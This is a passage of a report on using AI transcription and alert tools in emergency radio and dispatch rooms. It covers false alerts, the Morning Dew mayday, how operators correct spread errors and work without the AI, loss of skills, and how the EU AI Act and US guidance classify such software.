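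False alerts are a likely reason for the weak response. In the group that saw alerts, 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts (82%) were false. Across all the calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0% of arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%, but a dispatcher's own suspicion was correct about three times as often as an alert. Acting on every alert would have identified 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The total number of ambulances sent would have risen by only 2.7%, which a service might well accept to save lives, but most of the alerts an individual dispatcher sees are false.

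Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given dispatchers more training, and that future software needs to raise fewer false alerts. They also reported that undersized servers had left a quarter of the calls unprocessed. Their study appears to be the only randomised trial of such alerts so far, so nobody knows whether those changes would be enough. A radio operator may respond differently from a telephone dispatcher, who can check an alert immediately by asking whether the patient is breathing.

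### Transcripts and several channels at once

The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested a tool for operators who follow several radio channels at once. Microwaves & RF's *Maintaining Tactical Voice Communications* (2017) describes how the tool makes voices seem to come from different directions, displays transcripts and gives operators access to earlier messages. The company GlobalFlyte later used it for civilian emergency communications.

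*The Effects of a Net-Centric Communication Tool on Communication Monitoring* (Satterfield, Finomore and Castle, 2011) describes an experiment in which operators spent 12 minutes listening for critical messages while watching a tactical display for signs of enemy fire. They detected more critical events in both tasks with the tool than with a standard radio, and rated their mental workload as lower. The improvement on the display task suggests that easier listening left them more attention for other work.

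This is encouraging for using AI alongside the channel, but the transcripts may have contributed little. Separating the voices in space makes each one easier to follow, and replay lets an operator recover a missed message without text. Testing the tool with and without transcripts would show how much the text adds. The test would also need to include transcripts with as many errors as those from real police radio.

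### When the operator trusts the transcript too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. The Copenhagen dispatchers showed nearly the opposite, since they often ignored correct alerts. A transcript could still encourage automation bias. An alert interrupts the operator and calls for a decision, while a transcript only supplies an answer the operator may already be looking for, such as whether a digit was "five" or "nine". The operator can easily accept that answer without noticing that static had made the digit unclear.

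None of the experiments above measured this effect, so the figure of one half used earlier for adopted errors is only an illustration. A service could measure its own. It could play recorded positions to two groups of operators, one without text and one with transcripts into which the testers had put wrong digits. If h is the share of digits that the first group gets wrong and x the share of planted errors that the second group accepts, then:

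a = (x − h) / (1 − h)

If h is 5% and x is 24%, operators adopt 20% of the transcript's errors. If the transcript is wrong 5% of the time, the operator and the transcript would then both be wrong in 1.2% of cases.

The same test could compare different displays. A short delay may help, because text that appears only after the speaker has finished gives the operator time to form an opinion first. When an operator replays a doubtful message, hiding the text until the replay ends should have a similar benefit. Both ideas follow from the need for the operator to judge the audio independently of the text, but a service should test them before relying on them.

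### The Morning Dew

An accident from before such software existed best illustrates the case for a machine as a second listener. In the early hours of 29 December 1997, the sailing boat Morning Dew hit a jetty at the entrance to Charleston harbour in South Carolina. Thirteen-year-old Daniel Cornett made a four-second call on channel 16: "May … Mayday, U.S. Coast Guard, come in." He, his brother, his cousin and his father died.

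*The loss of Morning Dew and genesis of Rescue 21* (Webster, 2023), written by a retired Coast Guard captain, describes how a watch centre handled a garbled radio call. The only radio operator on duty was 17 feet from the console, refilling his coffee. He heard the call end with "U.S. Coast Guard, come in", but did not hear the word "Mayday". He answered 14 seconds later and tried several radio towers, but nobody replied. He tried again after a burst of static, then assumed that someone had been testing a radio or that the signal had come from far away. Procedure required him to replay the tape, but he neither replayed it nor logged the call.

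About four hours later, harbour pilots passed on a report of shouts from the water near a channel buoy. The operator told his supervisor, who asked a pilot boat to investigate but sent no Coast Guard boat or aircraft, and ended the effort before sunrise.

A correct transcript would have shown "Mayday" on the screen when the operator came back to the console. A keyword alert could have prompted him to replay the tape. According to Webster, the operator would have had to call his supervisor if he had heard the word. The later report of shouts would then have reached people who already knew about an unresolved mayday, and they might have searched harder.

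Everything beyond that is speculation. The caller gave no name or position, and Webster doubts that the recording alone could have led to a rescue at the time of the call. A direction finder received the signal but displayed a bearing only briefly and did not record it. A recogniser might also have missed the word, because the call was short, garbled and spoken by a frightened child, and recognisers do worst on messages like that. If the software had printed "radio check, U.S. Coast Guard, come in", it would have supported the operator's wrong guess and given him another reason not to replay the tape.

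Some of the later remedies did not need speech recognition. The Coast Guard put more people on watch and built Rescue 21, a system that uses towers to find the bearing to a transmitter and lets operators quickly replay a call and clean up the sound. Any test of a keyword alert for watch officers should compare it with these simpler aids, using short, garbled recordings like the Morning Dew's call.

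## Recovery: how an operator undoes an error and works without the AI

To recover from an AI error, an operator has to establish what was said, correct everyone who acted on the error, and continue safely, if necessary without the AI. Establishing what was said requires the original audio, and correcting others requires a record of where the error went. The evidence below on how people cope when automation fails comes from aviation, medicine and laboratory experiments, not from radio rooms. Draft European guidance applies the EU's strictest AI rules to software that judges how urgent an emergency call is, but not to software that only transcribes the call.

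### Redirecting the lifeboat

Suppose the transcript of the Nora Jane's call showed "two nine minutes north", and the watch officer sent a lifeboat to that position, four nautical miles too far north. A few minutes later, a bearing from a direction finder doesn't match the position. The officer now doubts it but doesn't know the right one. If the officer tells the lifeboat crew straight away, they can choose a course that suits both possibilities.

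If the software links each line of text to its audio, the officer can replay the call in 12 seconds, which settles the question if the recording is clear. Otherwise, the officer has to search the recording of a busy channel, and will start in the wrong place if the log shows when the text appeared instead of when the skipper spoke.

If static covers the digit, replaying the recording won't recover it, and the officer has to ask the skipper. "Nora Jane, say again your latitude" is better than "Confirm two nine minutes north", because a frightened person may just agree. The officer then reads the answer back. This works only while the skipper can still reply, which becomes less likely as the boat fills with water.

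The radio's distress button can give the officer a position that doesn't depend on the voice call. It sends an alert by digital selective calling (DSC), a system for sending short coded messages between marine radios. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Drill Down, Issue #21*, the radio adds the vessel's position to the alert automatically if it is connected to GPS. On VHF, it repeats the alert about every four minutes until another station acknowledges it or someone stops it, so the alert can continue after the crew has left the microphone. If the skipper has only called by voice, the officer can ask them to press the button, which is easier than reading out another set of coordinates.

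A DSC position can also be wrong. Without GPS, the crew has to enter it by hand, and the US rules that the Coast Guard cites require an update only every four hours. A boat travelling at six knots could be 24 miles from a position entered four hours earlier, which is six times the error in the transcript, so the officer needs to check the time the alert gives for the position. A fresh GPS position at 51 degrees 25 minutes would strongly support "two five", especially if a bearing from a station well to the side also fits.

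The time lost to the error depends on where the lifeboat started. Suppose it left a harbour ten miles due north of the Nora Jane at 25 knots. The wrong position lies on its route, about 14 minutes out. If the officer corrects the position before the lifeboat gets there, the crew loses no time and reaches the Nora Jane after 24 minutes. If the crew first spends half an hour searching the wrong place, they arrive after 54 minutes. A lifeboat coming from 12 miles due east would lose about 11 minutes even if it turned south as soon as it reached the wrong position.

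Meanwhile, the Nora Jane drifts. If her position was accurate to within r miles and she drifts at up to v knots in an unknown direction, the area to search after t hours is:

A = π × (r + v × t)²

If r is half a mile and v is one knot, the area is about 2.5 square miles after 24 minutes and 6.2 square miles after 54 minutes. A late correction therefore adds travelling time and enlarges the remaining search.

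### Correcting everyone who has the wrong position

By the time the officer finds the right latitude, the wrong one may have reached several people and programs.

| Where the error went | How to correct it | How to check the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat and helicopter | Give the new position by radio and cancel the old one | Each crew reads it back, and their tracks change |
| Ships that heard a relayed distress call | Broadcast the new position | Only ships that reply have confirmed it |
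| Incident log | Add a timed correction and keep the original entry | The next officer on duty can see both |
| Map | Move the pin and mark the old position as wrong | Compare the pin with the position in the log |
| AI summary | Correct the text it draws on, then produce a new summary | Read the position in the new summary |

Suppose six people or programs have the wrong position, and each correction has a 95% chance of succeeding. If these chances are independent, all six corrections will succeed about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). About one time in four, at least one of the six would still be using the wrong position. The officer can reduce this risk by following up with each recipient until they confirm, but that requires a list of recipients. A system that sends positions to other screens automatically should therefore record where it sent them, so that the officer does not have to remember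 or guess.

Software can also bring the error back. If the officer corrects the map but not the transcript, a summary program that runs every few minutes may copy "two nine" from the transcript again. A program that extracts positions might also pick up the cancelled number if the officer broadcasts "disregard two nine, the position is two five". The officer can avoid repeating the wrong digits by saying "cancel the position I gave at 14:20" and then giving the new coordinates. A service could easily test its software with a few such messages.

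Deleting the incorrect entry would hide why the lifeboat went north. An investigator needs the original audio, the first transcript, the correction and the time of each.

### Why recovery is harder when the AI is in the channel

When the AI leaves the radio audio unchanged, the officer can replay the skipper's own voice. If the officer heard the position through an AI translator's synthetic voice, a recording made after the translation contains the same wrong digit, so the system has to record the audio before the AI changes it. Asking the skipper again through the same translator may not help, but a human interpreter or a DSC alert would provide a separate check.

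If noise removal runs inside each receiver, the control room's recording doesn't show what the lifeboat crew heard. Their radio may have turned "five" into "nine" when the control room's did not. The officer would replay a correct message and have no reason to suspect that the crew had heard anything else. A readback from the crew would expose the error.

When the radio sends text instead of voice, the receiving operator can recover from an error only if the sender's device kept the recording and can still transmit it, or if the sender can answer a question.

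### Working without the AI

An operator can fall back on ordinary radio work only if the original sound is still available. The simplest arrangement is a direct path from the radio to the headset that doesn't depend on the AI, so an AI failure can't silence the channel. The operator should be able to switch to this path with one action, without opening a menu or asking a supervisor. Turning off the AI should also stop it from sending alerts and filling in forms, which could keep spreading errors after the operator has stopped reading the transcript.

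The display needs to show clearly when the AI has stopped, so that nobody mistakes a failure for a quiet channel. After a restart, the software should mark the period it missed, so that nobody later reads the gap as proof that no one called.

Staffing a control room for an AI failure is harder than wiring it for one. Suppose a room has 12 channels, and one person can follow two of them unaided or four with transcripts and alerts. The room needs six people without the AI and three with it. If managers reduce the shift to three, half the channels will have no listener when the software fails. Calling in more staff takes time, and a failure caused by overload would happen when radio traffic is heaviest. The control room can keep extra people on other duties nearby, arrange for a neighbouring centre to take some channels, or decide in advance which channels to leave. It can also combine several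 channels, but messages from different incidents would then compete for the same airtime.

Drills show whether these arrangements work. A trainer could play recorded traffic in a simulator, put a wrong digit into one transcript, and measure how long the operator takes to notice it, establish the right digit, and get a confirmed correction to every recipient. Another drill could stop the software without warning during a busy period. In airport security, software similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and then tells the screener they were a test. But on a live distress channel, a planted error could send a lifeboat to the wrong place, so these drills belong in a simulator.

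A good result in a few drills is weak evidence that operators catch errors reliably. If they missed one planted error in ten on average, they would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30 errors in a series of drills. To show a much lower miss rate, a service needs hundreds of trials, which it could collect from several centres.

### What happens to people's skills

Aviation has long experience of people taking over from automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft and scan its instruments, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map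 display and recognising failed instruments.

The corresponding skills in a control room are probably remembering who is where and noticing when an expected message hasn't come. An operator who has relied on a transcript for a year will still know how to use a radio, but may find it harder to keep track of six units' positions from voice alone. Regular shifts without the transcript would maintain this skill better than an annual lesson on switching off the software.

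In a more recent study from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to detect growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. But it suggests that people can get worse at noticing things within months, even when they use AI for only some of their work.

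Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments, mostly in laboratories. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when it failed. These losses were more likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. If this applies to radio, an operator should find it easier to take over from transcription software than from software that recommends which crew to send.

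### Whether checking uses up the time saved

An operator who checks the AI and stays ready to work without it can still save time, but not if they check everything. Suppose a transcript saves five seconds per message by reducing note-taking and repeats, and replaying a message takes 15 seconds. Over 1,000 messages, the transcripts save 83 minutes, while replaying every message would take 250 minutes. If a tenth of the messages contain doubtful critical items and the operator replays only those, the replays take 25 minutes, leaving a net saving of 58 minutes.

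The comparison is different for a distress position, because skipping a check saves the operator seconds but may lose the crew half an hour. If a check takes v seconds and an uncorrected error wastes L seconds, the check saves time on average when the probability that it prevents an error is greater than v / L. For a 15-second replay and a 30-minute search in the wrong place, that threshold is 15 / 1,800, or one call in 120. If one transcribed position in seven were wrong, as in the earlier example, and the operator already caught nine out of ten of those errors by ear, one position in 70 would still be wrong, so a replay would be worthwhile.

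The measured times only partly support this argument. A ten-second check of an address would use up little of the 70 seconds that Motorola Solutions hopes to save on translated calls, but that is a vendor's figure for telephone calls. It is unclear how much checking CISA's 70% figure includes. The Copenhagen alerts hardly sped up dispatchers, so a service can't assume that the AI will save time. The US Air Force experiment is more encouraging because operators reported less workload with the tool.

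The objection is strongest for staffing. A service that keeps enough people to work without the AI can't also save money on their salaries. It may instead gain better attention and fewer missed calls, and it should judge the purchase on those benefits.

### What the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers software intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, or prioritize their dispatch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples. Software that transcribes poor-quality emergency calls and picks out keywords is outside the category because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. The category does include software that transcribes a call and checks it for signs of a life-threatening emergency,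 even if the software only assists the call taker. The cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen closely fits that description.

The distinction is narrow, since both examples involve keywords. A tool that highlights the word "sinking" would probably fall outside the category, while one that labels the call "life-threatening" would fall inside it. Keeping a person in charge does not change the classification, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The draft is not binding.

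None of the examples for this category concerns radio traffic. For the meaning of "emergency call", the Commission refers to an EU definition built around a member of the public contacting a centre that receives requests for help. Messages between a dispatcher and crews fit this poorly, and it is unclear whether a mayday broadcast to every ship in range would count. But the parts of the category about dispatching don't require an emergency call, and the Commission accepts that search and rescue organisations may count as emergency services. Applied to radio, the draft suggests the following:

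| Software | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Transcript of a radio channel, with or without highlighted keywords | Not high-risk |
| Label that ranks a distress message by severity | Probably high-risk if it affects who gets help first |
| Program that chooses which lifeboat to send | High-risk |
| Noise remover built into a radio | Depends on separate rules for products |
| Any of these used only by armed forces | Outside the Act |

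A noise remover could be high-risk if it is a safety component of a radio that needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI qualifies only if its manufacturer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes AI intended only for user assistance or convenience. A company that sells a noise remover only as a way to make sound clearer might therefore avoid the high-risk rules, even though an operator is less likely to recover from a noise remover's errors than from errors in a transcript.

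The classification matters because the Act's high-risk duties closely match what an operator needs for recovery. The system must log events automatically, and the people overseeing it must be aware of automation bias and able to disregard its output and stop it safely. These duties don't apply to a radio transcription system that isn't high-risk, so a service would have to write them into its contract. The service would still have a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus weakened this from a duty to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

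The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for emergency call and dispatch software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public control room that buys dispatch software in 2027 and doesn't change it could therefore have until then to comply.

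The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a civilian rescue service share a transcription tool, the exclusion doesn't cover the rescue service's use.

### Other guidance and military tests

American guidance for emergency centres is less specific. CISA describes AI as a decision-support tool and advises centres to write an AI implementation plan. It also suggests covering data access, data management and cybersecurity in the plan for keeping the centre running during a disruption. This advice would apply to radio transcription in a dispatch centre, but it doesn't explain how staff should work without the AI or correct an error that has spread. APCO International, an association for emergency communications staff, announced in October 2025 that it was creating a standard on integrating AI into these centres (*Artificial Intelligence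 in Emergency Communications*).

In 2024, the European Emergency Number Association piloted transcription, translation, call triage and noise cancellation. Its *AI Special Project Final Report* gives recommendations based on the pilots for emergency call centres and AI companies. The pilots covered emergency call handling, so a service would have to adapt the advice to radio.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets more detailed requirements for testing. Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. They must keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see, which includes unfamiliar conditions and allows for faulty inputs. They must also support monitoring after the system enters service, including ways to disengage it or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. A test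 of radio transcription that follows the manual would therefore need to go beyond word error rate and include operators who receive wrong transcripts.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and excludes generative AI until test methods mature. It would probably cover a recogniser trained on recordings with transcripts, but it would not cover a language model that summarises a radio net. It is less clear whether it covers recognisers such as Whisper, which learn from paired examples but also generate text. The manual nevertheless lists hallucinations among the problems that test plans must account for. It doesn't apply to the U.S. Coast Guard, which is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security, or to police and fire services, but any of them could use its test of how users react when the software goes wrong.
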